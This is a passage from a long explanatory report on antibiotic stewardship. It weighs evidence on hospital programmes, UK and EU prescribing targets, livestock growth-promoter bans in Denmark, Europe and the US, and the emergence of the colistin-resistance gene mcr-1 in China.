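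Davey and colleagues were more cautious. In the 11 studies that measured resistant Gram-negative bacteria, resistance fell by a median of 12.9%, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35.3% fall to a 25.2% rise. They rated this evidence as very low certainty. *C. difficile* infections fell more consistently, by a median of 48.6% in seven studies, but this evidence was also rated very low certainty. The fall in *C. difficile* is easier to believe because antibiotics trigger the infection by killing competing gut bacteria, so avoiding an unnecessary course lowers a patient's risk immediately, even if resistance in the hospital doesn't fall.

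### Why resistance is harder to measure

Researchers can count days of antibiotic treatment for every patient, so a trial with a few hundred people can detect a change. Resistant infections are much rarer. A hospital that expects 20 a year could easily see anywhere from about 11 to 29 by chance. If its programme prevented 15% of them, the expected number would drop to 17, but the hospital could not detect that drop from a single year's count.

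Patients also bring in resistant bacteria from outside the hospital, where most antibiotics are used. A control group doesn't solve this problem, and it can also make the programme look less effective than it is. If half the wards in a hospital join a programme, bacteria still move between the two halves on hands, equipment and transferred patients, so the control wards share some of the benefit. Where resistance does little to hinder the bacteria's growth or survival, it may also take longer to decline than most studies last.

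When a programme restricts some antibiotics, doctors may prescribe more of others. At one British hospital in Baur and colleagues' analysis, restricting cephalosporins and quinolones reduced the use of both, and *C. difficile* infections fell. But doctors prescribed more penicillins and more of the drugs that treat *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often infects very ill patients. A German surgical intensive care unit cut its antibiotic use and saw less MRSA but more *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, which doctors use for many serious infections. Whether either hospital reduced resistance overall depends on which bacteria one counts.

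A recent study from Vietnam avoids some of these problems. *Context-specific impact of antimicrobial stewardship on antibiotic use and antibiotic resistance* (2026) covers a 12-month programme in two provincial hospitals and compares four treated wards and four control wards in each with their earlier trends. In the first hospital, antibiotic use fell immediately by 95.9 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, though the confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 180.8. In the second, total use did not change, but use of some drugs began to decline.

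*E. coli* became less resistant to two classes of antibiotics in both hospitals. *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital pneumonia, became less resistant to carbapenems in the first hospital and more resistant in the second. *Pseudomonas* became more resistant to at least one drug in each hospital. With so many combinations of bacterium and drug, resistance would rise or fall in some by chance. The programme also ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted hospitals everywhere. The study is reasonable evidence that stewardship can reduce antibiotic use in a middle-income country, but it doesn't clearly show whether stewardship reduces resistance.

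Few studies test whether stewardship programmes reduce resistance. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* (2026) describes a review of 113 studies of children's programmes, of which seven measured resistance directly. All seven reported favourable results, and the article concludes that stewardship directly drives resistance trends. Seven studies, 6% of the total, are too few to support that conclusion, especially since researchers may be more likely to report resistance when it has improved.

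### Access, Watch and Reserve

Total use is a crude target because some antibiotics promote resistance more than others. In 2017 WHO sorted key antibiotics into three classes, Access, Watch and Reserve (AWaRe), as the UK Health Security Agency's *Antibiotics consumption rate of AWaRe antibiotics all settings* explains. Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, are first or second choices for common infections and carry a lower risk of resistance. Watch drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, carry a higher risk, so doctors should use them for a narrower set of infections. Reserve drugs, such as colistin, are for infections that resist everything else.

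The classes let governments discourage overuse without discouraging basic treatment. At the United Nations in 2024, states set a goal for Access drugs to make up at least 70% of human antibiotic use worldwide. The right share varies between settings. NHS England's *Guidance on delivery of the antimicrobial prescribing targets* sets different levels for general practices and hospitals, because hospitals have a greater need for broad-spectrum drugs.

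But a country can raise its Access share without cutting its use of any antibiotic. A country that uses 10 million doses each of Access and Watch drugs has an Access share of 50%. It could reach 70% by cutting Watch use to 4.3 million doses or by raising Access use to 23.3 million. The share would be the same whether the extra Access doses helped people with untreated pneumonia or were wasted on people with colds.

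### Britain's targets and results

The United Kingdom has tried most of these methods at national scale. Its 2013–2018 strategy aimed for an initial 4% cut in primary care prescribing, and at one stage the National Health Service (NHS) offered a financial reward for a 1% reduction. In 2019 the government adopted a more ambitious five-year plan. The public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that the government had met, or was on track to meet, only one of its five targets (*Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance*, 2025). That was the target for farm animals, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *New report from the National Audit Office highlights government efforts*. Hospital Pharmacy Europe lists the main targets. The infection figure below comes from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government ‘a long way off’ from meeting targets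 to control AMR infections*.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut antimicrobial use in people by 15% by 2024 | Not met |
| Cut specified drug-resistant infections by 10% by 2025 | 13% above the 2018 baseline in England by 2023 |
| Halve Gram-negative bloodstream infections linked to healthcare | Not met or on track |
| Report the share of prescriptions backed by a diagnostic test | Not met |
| Cut antibiotic use in food-producing animals by 25% from 2016 to 2020 | Met |

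Prescribing fell even though the first target was missed. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*, NHS antibiotic use in England fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, from 17.8 to 15.9 defined daily doses per 1,000 people per day. A defined daily dose is a standard adult amount, which lets researchers add up different drugs. These totals exclude private prescriptions, which came to another 0.48 doses in 2025. Even if there had been no private prescriptions in 2019, combined use would still have fallen by about 8%.

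Over the same six years, resistant bloodstream infections in England rose by 16.8%, from 18,086 to 21,129. Stewardship may have kept the rise smaller, but there is no comparable population without it to test this against. Part of the increase comes from a rise in bloodstream infections generally. The UK Health Security Agency's *ESPAUR report 2024 to 2025 extended summary* shows that the rate of bloodstream infection rose by 5.2% between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. Resistant infections are also linked to age and deprivation, which prescribing less does not change. Almost half of the resistant cases in 2025 were in people over 74, and the rate was 44% higher in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived.

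The government's current plan is less ambitious than the old one. It aims to reduce human antibiotic use by 5% from the 2019–20 level by 2029, which England seems to have achieved already. If so, the target now serves more to prevent a rebound than to encourage further restraint.

Results in the European Union are similar. UA.News' *Antibiotic-resistant infections rose in the EU in 2025* reports that antibiotic use was 5% below its 2019 level, while the target is a 20% cut by 2030. Use had fallen by 6.9% in a single year, so in 2024 it must have been about 2% above the 2019 level. Access drugs made up 62.5% of use, short of the EU's 65% target. The EU had met only one of its five targets, the one for MRSA bloodstream infections, which were 19% below the 2019 level. Bloodstream infections from carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* had risen by 72%, against a target of a 5% cut. Such strains spread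 readily between hospital patients, so isolation and hand hygiene may matter at least as much as prescribing.

### Where nobody writes a prescription

These reductions are small compared with the growth elsewhere. Using pharmaceutical sales data, Eili Klein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that antibiotic use in 67 countries rose from 29.5 billion defined daily doses in 2016 to 34.3 billion in 2023, an increase of about 11% per person. The total increase was about 120 times the fall in England since 2019, which comes to roughly 40 million doses a year. Some of the extra antibiotics will have gone to people who previously couldn't get treatment, but sales data can't show how much.

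Stewardship programmes are designed for settings where doctors control access to antibiotics. Where shops sell them without a prescription, a programme has no prescriptions to approve or review, and health authorities may have no record of who supplied what. Without those records, they could not identify the top fifth of sellers and send them letters like England's. Shopkeepers also earn money from each packet they sell, whereas most English GPs earn nothing extra by prescribing. Banning sales without a prescription would help only where people can reach a clinic. Elsewhere, a ban could cut off the only source of treatment for a child with pneumonia.

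In a hospital without a laboratory, a doctor reviewing treatment on the third day may have no new information except whether the patient looks better. If the patient does, the doctor can't tell whether a narrower drug would work as well, so continuing the broad-spectrum one feels safest. *Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Antibiotic Consumption* (2026) notes that hospitals in low- and middle-income countries often have limited capacity for diagnosis and surveillance. NIHR's *Carefully managed antibiotic use could halve antibiotic resistant infections* lists staff shortages, lack of money and patients' expectations among the barriers to stewardship even in Britain.

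Poorer countries face the greatest obstacles to stewardship and have the least research on it. Van Dijck, Vlieghe and Cox (2018), in *Antibiotic stewardship interventions in hospitals in low-and middle-income countries*, found 27 suitable studies, from 11 middle-income countries and only two low-income ones, and judged 24 of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias. There is more evidence from richer countries outside Europe and North America. *Implementation of Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reviews 14 studies and reports lower antibiotic use and fewer multidrug-resistant cases, but also gaps in data and training.

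Technology can't always replace a laboratory. *Protocols, policies and practices for antimicrobial stewardship in hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a smartphone tool that helped doctors in Bangladesh and Mali judge whether a child's diarrhoea was viral or bacterial. In a randomised trial, the share of children given antibiotics was 4.2 percentage points lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included zero. Training people may work better. In three hospitals in Nepal, infection specialists trained local doctors to review prescriptions for patients with wounds and burns, and the average time on intravenous antibiotics fell from 10.1 to 8.8 days. However, this was a before–after comparison over little more than a year, and it has the same weaknesses as such comparisons in richer countries.

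## What did the European and American limits on growth promoters achieve?

Antibiotic use should be easier to cut on farms than in hospitals, because many of the animals that get the drugs aren't ill. Growth promoters are antibiotics that farmers give to healthy animals in low doses to make them gain weight faster. European countries banned them, at first a few drugs at a time, and the European Union has since also restricted preventive use. The United States instead asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics (those from classes doctors also use) for growth promotion. Sales fell under both approaches. In Europe, some kinds of resistance in farm animals fell too, but a benefit to patients is much harder to show.

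### Penicillin for pigs

In the 1940s, researchers looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12 for animal feed tried the by-products of fermenting *Streptomyces aureofaciens*, a bacterium that makes the antibiotic chlortetracycline. Chickens that ate them grew much faster. *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry* describes how the researchers traced the effect to the antibiotic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved antibiotics as feed additives in 1951, and farmers could buy them without a vet's prescription. Britain followed in 1953, when Parliament relaxed its controls on penicillin. One member asked whether they had "all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs" (quoted in Stewart, 2023, *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*).

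Farmers had good reason to want growth promoters. *Antibiotics and Opportunities of Their Alternatives in Pig Production* reports an expected benefit in pigs of 4% to 16% more weight gain and 2% to 7% better feed efficiency. By the late 1950s, more than half of the pigs, poultry and calves in a few European countries were getting growth promoters, according to *Last Call for Replacement of Antimicrobials in Animal Production*.

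An epidemic of drug-resistant *Salmonella* in the 1960s led the British government to appoint a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. The committee's 1969 report proposed that farmers use a drug for growth promotion only if it had little or no use as a medicine and would not weaken other medicines by spreading resistance. *Organic Acids and Potential for Modifying the Avian Gastrointestinal Tract* lists drugs that failed this test, including penicillin, two tetracyclines and tylosin. Britain had banned penicillin and tetracycline growth promoters by the early 1970s, as *Solutions to the Dilemma of Antibiotics Use in Livestock and Poultry Farming* reports. A European directive of 1970 also limited them, according to *Policies and strategies to control antimicrobial resistance in livestock production*.

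Yet *Toxic confusion*, a history of antibiotic regulation in West German farming, concludes that Britain's reforms reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance. The ban covered drugs only when they were used as growth promoters, so vets could still prescribe them as medicines. Farmers could also buy other growth promoters that seemed to have no medical value, including avoparcin, a chemical relative of vancomycin. Bacteria that resist avoparcin also resist vancomycin, and by the 1990s doctors depended on vancomycin to treat infections that resisted almost everything else.

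### Denmark's ban, a few drugs at a time

In 1986, Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters, when practically all its feed for pigs and broilers (chickens raised for meat) contained them. According to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*, the Federation of Swedish Farmers adopted a policy of restrictive use in 1981 and requested a total ban in 1984, amid an intense public debate. A ban would have appealed to farmers who wanted to stop using growth promoters, because their Swedish competitors would have to stop too.

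Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in May 1995, after researchers found vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE), a kind of gut bacteria, in its livestock. The EU followed in 1997. *Vancomycin drug resistance, an emerging threat to animal and public health* reports that Danish farms used over 24,000 kg of avoparcin for growth promotion, while doctors used about 24 kg of vancomycin. Denmark also capped vets' profits from selling antibiotics, which removed an incentive to prescribe them, according to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*.

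Banning avoparcin alone hardly reduced Denmark's use of growth promoters, because farmers bought more of another one, tylosin. Sales of tylosin for growth promotion rose from 37 tonnes in 1994 to 68 tonnes in 1996, according to WHO's *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003), the report of an international review panel. The 1996 figure was higher than the total for all antimicrobials that Danish farmers used to treat sick animals that year.

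Denmark banned a second growth promoter, virginiamycin, in January 1998. The next month the cattle and broiler industries voluntarily gave up all growth promoters in response to consumers' concerns, and pig farmers stopped using them in animals over 35 kg. By the end of 1999 pig farmers had stopped using them in younger pigs too. Some EU bans took effect in the same period, so the last steps were only partly voluntary. Denmark had about 13,500 pig producers, but two farmer-owned cooperatives slaughtered 95% of the pigs, which probably made a voluntary agreement easier to enforce.

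| Year | Growth promoters (tonnes) | Treatment (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 115.8 | 89.9 | 205.7 |
| 1996 | 105.5 | 48.0 | 153.5 |
| 1998 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 106.6 |
| 1999 | 12.3 | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| 2000 | 0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 2001 | 0.01 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

### Why treatment increased

Total antimicrobial use in 2001 was 54% lower than in 1994 and 39% lower than in 1996, so treatment replaced only part of what farmers had given up. The amount used for treatment nearly doubled between 1996 and 2001, and critics of the ban could argue that farmers had changed the reason they gave for using some of the drugs. WHO's panel preferred to compare 2001 with 1994, the previous peak, and on that basis treatment had hardly changed. Neither year is an ideal baseline. The 1994 figure comes from an older and possibly incomplete data source, and treatment in 1996 may have been unusually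 low because vets had just lost much of their profit from selling the drugs.

The increase was mostly in weaners, young pigs that have recently left their mothers. Piglets are weaned at about four weeks old, and many get diarrhoea after this change in diet and surroundings. Some growth promoters had been preventing it, particularly olaquindox and carbadox, which act on a wider range of bacteria than the others. The EU banned both in 1999 because they might be toxic to farm workers, so Danish farmers would have lost them anyway.

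In a study of about 120 Danish farms, treatment of weaners rose after the change from about 0.8 to 1.5 daily doses per pig per month and was still at that level a year later. Treatment of older pigs rose from 0.2 to 0.4 but returned to its previous level within 12 months. The drugs vets prescribed more often included tetracyclines, penicillins and macrolides, which doctors also use to treat people.

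Even so, the animals' exposure fell by much more than the weight of drugs sold. WHO's panel estimated that before the ban most pigs and broilers received antimicrobials for most of their lives. By 2001 the average pig received them for 7.9 days of a life of about 170 days, and the average broiler for 0.4 days of about 42. Weight is a poor measure of exposure because drugs differ in strength. A daily treatment dose is 4 mg per kg of pig for tylosin and 25 mg for chlortetracycline, so a tonne of tylosin provides about six times as many doses.

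### What happened to resistance in the animals

Resistance fell sharply in the bacteria that the growth promoters had acted on. In broilers, the share of *Enterococcus faecium* resistant to three of the drugs, including avoparcin, fell from 60–80% to 5–35%. Vancomycin resistance later fell further, and *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) reported that under 3% of the *E. faecium* from broilers were resistant to it in 2005.

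These bacteria became rare but did not disappear. Denmark's monitoring programme tests bacteria without first selecting for resistance, so it estimates how common resistant bacteria are. A more sensitive method uses vancomycin to kill bacteria that aren't resistant to it, and can therefore detect a few resistant cells among millions. Hao and colleagues report in *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* that this method still found VRE in 47% of broiler droppings 15 years after the EU's ban.

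VRE in pigs did not decline in the first few years after the avoparcin ban. Nearly all of it belonged to a single strain, which carried genes for resisting vancomycin and macrolides on the same mobile piece of DNA. Tylosin is a macrolide, so each use of it favoured bacteria that also resisted vancomycin. This effect, called co-selection, can also defeat a hospital's attempt to limit one drug. Danish pig farmers had been using more tylosin since the ban. Tylosin use dropped in 1998, and VRE in pigs fell significantly in 1999 and 2000. Hammerum and colleagues concluded that tylosin use had sustained VRE in pigs after the ban.

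Macrolide resistance fell as well. The share of *E. faecium* from pigs that resisted the macrolide erythromycin dropped from 80% in 1997 to under 20%, even though vets were prescribing more tylosin, another macrolide, for sick pigs. This suggests that long-term, low-dose use had spread resistance more than short treatments had. But the ban had no visible effect on resistance in *E. coli*, which causes far more human disease than enterococci do, because most of the growth promoters hardly affected *E. coli*. Tetracycline resistance rose in *Salmonella* from pigs, probably in part because vets were prescribing more tetracycline.

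A newer study, *Narasin used as a feed additive in conventional rearing of broilers* (2026), suggests another reason why VRE has lasted in poultry. It reports that narasin can favour vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium*. Narasin is an ionophore, one of a group of drugs that many farmers give broilers to control an intestinal parasite and that also kill some bacteria. Regulators have generally regarded ionophores as safe for medicine because doctors don't use them, but a drug with no medical use can still help preserve resistance to one that doctors use. Denmark's broiler farms used ionophores throughout the ban.

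### The evidence in people

Denmark banned growth promoters as a precaution. Few Danish patients had infections resistant to these drugs before or after the ban, so a fall in such infections would have been hard to detect. Researchers instead looked for resistant bacteria in healthy people.

In 1996, 7 of 24 samples of *E. faecium* from healthy Danish volunteers resisted streptogramins, the class that includes virginiamycin, and in 2002 none of 19 did. But erythromycin resistance in a related species, *E. faecalis*, rose from 8 of 97 samples to 10 of 27, possibly because vets were treating more pigs with tylosin. None of the bacteria in either year resisted vancomycin. The two changes in resistance look too large to be chance, but the samples were small and the two groups of volunteers may not have been comparable, and WHO's panel called for larger studies.

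Results from the Netherlands are more encouraging. *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock* describes a study in which VRE became significantly less common in both animals and healthy people within two years of the avoparcin ban. That is reasonable evidence that people had been acquiring resistant bacteria or resistance genes from livestock, and Hammerum and colleagues cite experiments in which enterococci passed on resistance genes in the human gut. The Dutch study does not show how many infections the ban prevented. According to the narasin study, infections with vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium* are still increasing in many countries, and hospitals have their own strains and also use a lot of antibiotics.

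### The cost to farmers, and the industry's case

WHO's panel put the net cost of Denmark's ban at 7.75 Danish kroner (€1.04) per pig, just over 1% of the cost of production. That is roughly €1,700 a year for an average producer. Danish pork production continued to rise. Poultry farmers had no net loss, because their savings on growth promoters offset the cost of the extra feed, about 2.3% more, that their birds needed for the same growth.

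These estimates leave out what farmers spent on changing their buildings and methods, which the panel thought might have been substantial for some. National averages can also hide farms that did badly. The panel reported that weaners grew more slowly and more of them died.

American farm and drug companies emphasized these problems more. A coalition of them objected that the panel had assumed the health benefits without demonstrating them, according to The Pig Site's *Industry Coalition Questions WHO Recommendation On Antibiotics* (2003). This was a fair description of the evidence in people at the time, though the fall in resistance in animals was well documented. The coalition also said that Europe's bans had harmed animals. It relied on a journal review, described in AVMA's *WHO weighs in on antimicrobial debate again*, that reported more disease after the withdrawals, including necrotic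 enteritis, a gut infection in poultry. eFeedLink's *EU Ban on Antibiotic May Be Bad for Animal Health* (2003) notes that the review followed a meeting sponsored by Elanco, a maker of animal drugs. In Denmark, necrotic enteritis remained a minor problem, but ionophores probably helped prevent it there.

Researchers argued for years over how much the ban had harmed Danish pigs. Hao and colleagues claimed that gut disease had risen by 600% and piglet mortality from 2.7% to 3.5%. In a commentary on that review, Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017) replied that neither paper cited for the 600% figure contained it, and that the mortality figures compared only the years just before and after the ban. A short comparison can exaggerate the damage because farmers need time to improve hygiene or wean piglets later. Swedish farmers also saw more deaths and slower growth after weaning, but *Weaner production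 with low antimicrobial usage* cites research that, contrary to WHO's panel, did not find the same in Denmark. The Danish ban probably caused some extra illness in young pigs, but it did not do lasting damage to the industry. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and advocacy organisation, emphasises Denmark's growing livestock output in its reply to the industry.

A newer estimate from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covers livestock worldwide. Food Ingredients First's *UN FAO* (2026) reports that the most severe phase-out of growth promoters would cost farmers about $53 billion by 2040, while losses from resistance could reach about $318 billion in the worst scenarios. Subtracting the first figure from the second doesn't give the benefit of a ban, because resistance would cause some losses even without growth promoters.

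### Europe turns to preventive use

The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from January 2006. Farmers could still use ionophores against parasites, and vets could still prescribe antibiotics for whole herds.

In the Netherlands, banning growth promoters did not by itself reduce total antibiotic use. Vets prescribed more antibiotics as farmers stopped using growth promoters. The Dutch government then set targets to cut antibiotic sales for livestock from their 2009 level by 20% by 2011 and by half by 2013. Farmers had to draw up health plans with a vet, and an independent institute compared each farm's use with a benchmark for similar farms. The sector met the 2013 target but missed a later target of a 70% cut by 2015.

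Regulation 2019/6, which took effect in January 2022, limits the preventive use of antibiotics across the EU. It forbids farmers to use them routinely or to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry. Vets may prescribe antibiotics preventively only in exceptional cases, and only for individual animals. They may still treat a whole group when some of its animals are ill, the infection is likely to spread, and no good alternative exists. The regulation also extends some of these rules to imported animal products.

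Sales of veterinary antimicrobials had fallen a long way before the regulation. The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe (2025) credits 12 years of voluntary monitoring with contributing to a 50% drop. The European Medicines Agency's *European Sales and Use of Antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (2025) reports EU sales in 2024 of 89.6 mg per "population correction unit" (roughly a kilogram of livestock). That was 24.3% below the 2018 level, and the EU aims for a 50% cut by 2030. But sales were lowest in 2022 and rose in both 2023 and 2024. The 2024 increase was 5.1%, with almost no change in the estimated weight of animals.

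Group treatment is still normal in the EU. Products that farmers mainly give to whole groups, usually in feed or water, made up 86% of sales for food-producing animals in 2024. Some of those groups will have included sick animals, so the figure doesn't prove that farmers are breaking the rules. Sales figures also can't show whether the exception for group treatment has become routine.

### America's voluntary route

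American regulators had similar worries at about the same time as Swann. *Dose Imprecision and Resistance* describes a 1972 FDA task force report on antibiotics in animal feed. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval for penicillin and most uses of tetracyclines in feed, but Congress told it to do more research first. The FDA never held the hearings it needed to go ahead, and it formally dropped the proposals in 2011.

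Withdrawing an approval against a manufacturer's wishes could take years for each drug, so in 2013 the FDA issued Guidance 213, asking drug companies to voluntarily remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics. All the affected companies agreed, and the changes were complete by January 2017. After that, farmers could no longer legally use those drugs in feed for growth, because American law prohibits using medicated feed in ways not listed on the label.

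In 2015 FDA also extended its requirement for a "veterinary feed directive", a vet's written order for a drug in feed. The extension covered medically important drugs that farmers had been able to buy over the counter, according to CDFA, California's agriculture department. Farmers could still legally use other antibiotics, including ionophores, for growth promotion. These other drugs made up 44% of American antibiotic sales for food animals in 2023, based on figures in CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*.

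Sales of medically important antibiotics peaked in 2015 at about 9.7 million kg and had fallen by nearly half by 2017. Some of the fall came in 2016, before the label changes were complete, and SEJ's *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024* credits food companies as well as the federal rules. After 2017 sales stayed fairly steady, and in 2023 they were 37% below the peak (FDA 2024). In 2024 they rose by 16% to about 7.1 million kg, 27% below the peak, according to FDA's next annual summary. EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), from an American campaign group, notes that meat production rose by less than 1%, too little for extra animals to explain the increase. More disease might explain it, but FDA has no farm records that could confirm this or rule it out.

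### The same drug for a different purpose

Guidance 213 left "disease prevention" on drug labels as an approved use. Suppose 20 pigs in a barn of 1,000 fall ill. Giving an antibiotic to those 20 is treatment, and giving it to all 1,000 counts as disease control on American labels. If no pig is ill, giving it to all 1,000 is prevention if a vet orders it against a likely infection, and growth promotion if the farmer only wants heavier pigs. Prevention and growth promotion can involve the same drug in the same feed, and the bacteria face the same selection in both cases.

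Requiring a vet's order makes it harder to disguise growth promotion as disease prevention, but a vet can usually name some infection that animals in a crowded barn are at risk of. Some drug labels have also set no limit on how long preventive use can last. The *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, by two EU agencies, notes that growth promotion and prevention were not always clearly separate, and that some growth promoters, such as tylosin, also acted against bacteria elsewhere in the animal's body. In Denmark, growth promoters seem to have helped mainly by preventing disease. The panel found no effect on growth in broilers and only a small one in pigs.

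The loophole clearly did not cancel out the rule, because sales would not have dropped so far by 2017 if every American farmer had relabelled growth promotion as prevention. But some of the remaining American use may be prevention that Danish law would forbid. Danish vets may prescribe antimicrobials only for clinical disease, according to *Persistent Spatial Clusters of Prescribed Antimicrobials among Danish Pig Farms*. Nobody can say how much of the American use falls into this category, because sales data don't record why a farmer used a drug.

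American poultry companies went further than the FDA asked. Several promised chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever", which ruled out ionophores as well as medically important drugs. The promise also limited treatment, because chicken from a flock treated with antibiotics could no longer carry the label. Tyson Foods in 2023 and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A in 2024 replaced the promise with a weaker one, to avoid only antibiotics that are important to human medicine.

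Sales of medically important antibiotics for chickens rose by 79% in 2024. Companies that kept even the weaker pledges would not have bought more of these drugs, so those pledges do not explain the rise. Chickens accounted for only 4% of sales and roughly an eighth of the total increase. Pigs and cattle, which the chicken companies' pledges never covered, accounted for 84% of sales.

### Why some countries cut more than others

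| Place | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, all food animals | 1994–2001 | −54% |
| European Union | 2018–2024 | −24% |
| United States, medically important drugs | 2015–2024 | −27% |
| United Kingdom, all animals | 2014–2025 | −56% |
| United Kingdom, pigs | 2015–2025 | −72% |

The periods and methods differ, so these figures can't rank the countries exactly. The American figure, for instance, isn't adjusted for changes in the number of animals. Still, the figures don't support the simple view that Europe's strict limits succeeded while America's looser ones failed.

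The British figures in FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* and *UK pig antibiotic use down 72% in a decade* count particularly against the view that binding law explains the results, because Britain had already banned growth promoters and its later cuts came largely through targets that farming organisations set for themselves. Antibiotic sales also vary widely under the EU's common rules. In 2024, they ranged from 1.8 to 112.9 mg per kg of livestock across the 29 countries that report to the European Medicines Agency. Some of that variation reflects which animals each country keeps, but a common law has plainly not made countries behave alike. Laws do have the advantage of being harder to abandon. A Danish farmer can't decide to bring back growth promoters the way Tyson could drop its pledge when it became inconvenient.

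Records from individual farms seem to matter more. Since 2000, Denmark's VetStat system has recorded which farm each drug goes to, the type and age of animal, the illness and the prescribing vet. When antimicrobial use in Danish pigs rose by 27% between 2002 and 2004, officials could see large regional differences and issued new guidelines to vets. In 2010 Denmark introduced its Yellow Card scheme, which orders farms above a set level of use to reduce it. *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage* (Lopes Antunes and Jensen, 2020) assessed the scheme with monthly records from each herd. The Netherlands also compared farms, and Britain's electronic medicines book covers more than 94% of its pig production. Officials need such records to tell heavy users from average ones, but countries that keep them also tend to be serious about restraint in other ways, so the records don't deserve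 all the credit.

American officials don't have that information, and most of Europe is only starting to collect it. Broadfoot (2026), in *Antibiotic use data collection in UK and Europe*, points out that sales data can't track use in each species because vets can use many products in more than one species. EU countries must now report use by species, but those with nearly complete data hold only 23% of the EU's cattle and 51% of its pigs.

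Limits on preventive antibiotic use should help in principle, because a ban on growth promoters doesn't cover that use. Denmark's experience is consistent with this, but the EU's wider limits have not yet had a clear effect, and antibiotic sales rose in both years after they were introduced.

Danish farmers also had unusually little to lose. By the 1990s their farms were modern enough that growth promoters added little, and the loss of about 1% per pig was small enough that the industry gave them up before the law required it. Lower use may also have helped on the farm. Defra's *Public and animal health benefit from record low sales of veterinary antibiotics* (2025), from the British government, reports falling resistance in most livestock species, although resistance in *E. coli* from broilers rose despite lower use. WHO's panel expected broadly similar results in other countries, but warned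 that they would depend on the animals' health and living conditions. Farmers with sicker animals and worse housing would lose more by giving up the drugs.

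## Did China's ban on colistin in animal feed reduce resistance?

In 2017 China banned the antibiotic colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed. Colistin-resistant bacteria soon became much rarer in Chinese pigs and chickens, and fewer people carried the main gene responsible. Resistance fell far less in infections treated in hospitals. The ban probably caused much of the decline in animals, but researchers had no unaffected region for comparison because China imposed it everywhere at once.

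### From hospitals to farms and back

Colistin attacks the outer membrane of Gram-negative bacteria such as *E. coli*. Doctors began using it in the 1950s, but it was so toxic that for decades they rarely gave it in forms that spread through the body, as *The First Report of mcr-1-Carrying Escherichia coli Originating from Animals in Serbia* explains. From the mid-2000s, bacteria resistant to carbapenems spread around the world. Colistin was one of the few drugs that still killed them, so doctors accepted its side effects and kept it as a last resort.

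Farmers had kept using colistin in the meantime. In National Geographic's *Last-Ditch Drug Resistance*, the Belgian public-health scientist Boudewijn Catry gives two reasons: doctors seemed unlikely ever to want such a toxic drug, and regulators had taken other drugs away from farms to protect them for medicine. Colistin was also easy to give by mouth to a whole herd. Limits on some antibiotics had therefore encouraged farmers to use another that hospitals turned out to need. The EU's 2006 ban covered growth promotion but not prevention, and polymyxins, the class that includes colistin, remained the fifth best-selling class of animal antibiotics in Europe.

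Chinese farms first used colistin in the 1980s. According to *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*, it was a common feed additive from 2009, and production of colistin premix reached about 30,000 tonnes in 2015. Premix is colistin blended with a carrier for mixing into feed, so the drug was only part of that weight.

### A gene that could move

Before 2015, the only known colistin resistance came from mutations in the chromosome. This resistance was often unstable and slowed the bacteria's growth, and one bacterium could not pass it to another. *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1 in animals and human beings* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reported a colistin resistance gene, *mcr-1*, on a plasmid, which bacteria can copy to one another. While monitoring *E. coli* from Chinese farm animals, the researchers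 had noticed resistance rising faster than chromosomal mutations could easily explain. They mixed a resistant strain from a pig on an intensive farm in Shanghai with susceptible *E. coli*, and some of the susceptible bacteria became resistant. The gene produces an enzyme that alters the part of the outer membrane where colistin binds.

In laboratory tests, between one in ten and one in 1,000 of the receiving cells picked up the plasmid. When the researchers inserted it into other bacteria, it also protected *Pseudomonas* and a strain of *Klebsiella* that already made an enzyme against carbapenems. Doctors would have almost no drugs left to treat an infection resistant to both carbapenems and colistin. In mice, colistin doses modelled on human treatment cut an ordinary *E. coli* infection more than a thousandfold, but cut the same strain with *mcr-1* only a little over tenfold. The plasmid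 also survived 14 days of growth without colistin, so Liu and colleagues expected the gene to persist even if farms stopped using the drug.

They then screened bacteria from pigs, meat and patients.

| Source | Where and when | Samples with *mcr-1* |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs at slaughter | Two slaughterhouses supplied by farms in four southern provinces, 2012–14 | 166 of 804 (20.6%) |
| Raw pork and chicken | 30 markets and 27 supermarkets in Guangzhou, 2011–14 | 78 of 523 (14.9%) |
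| Hospital patients with infections | Two hospitals, in Guangdong and Zhejiang, 2014 | 16 of 1,322 (1.2%) |

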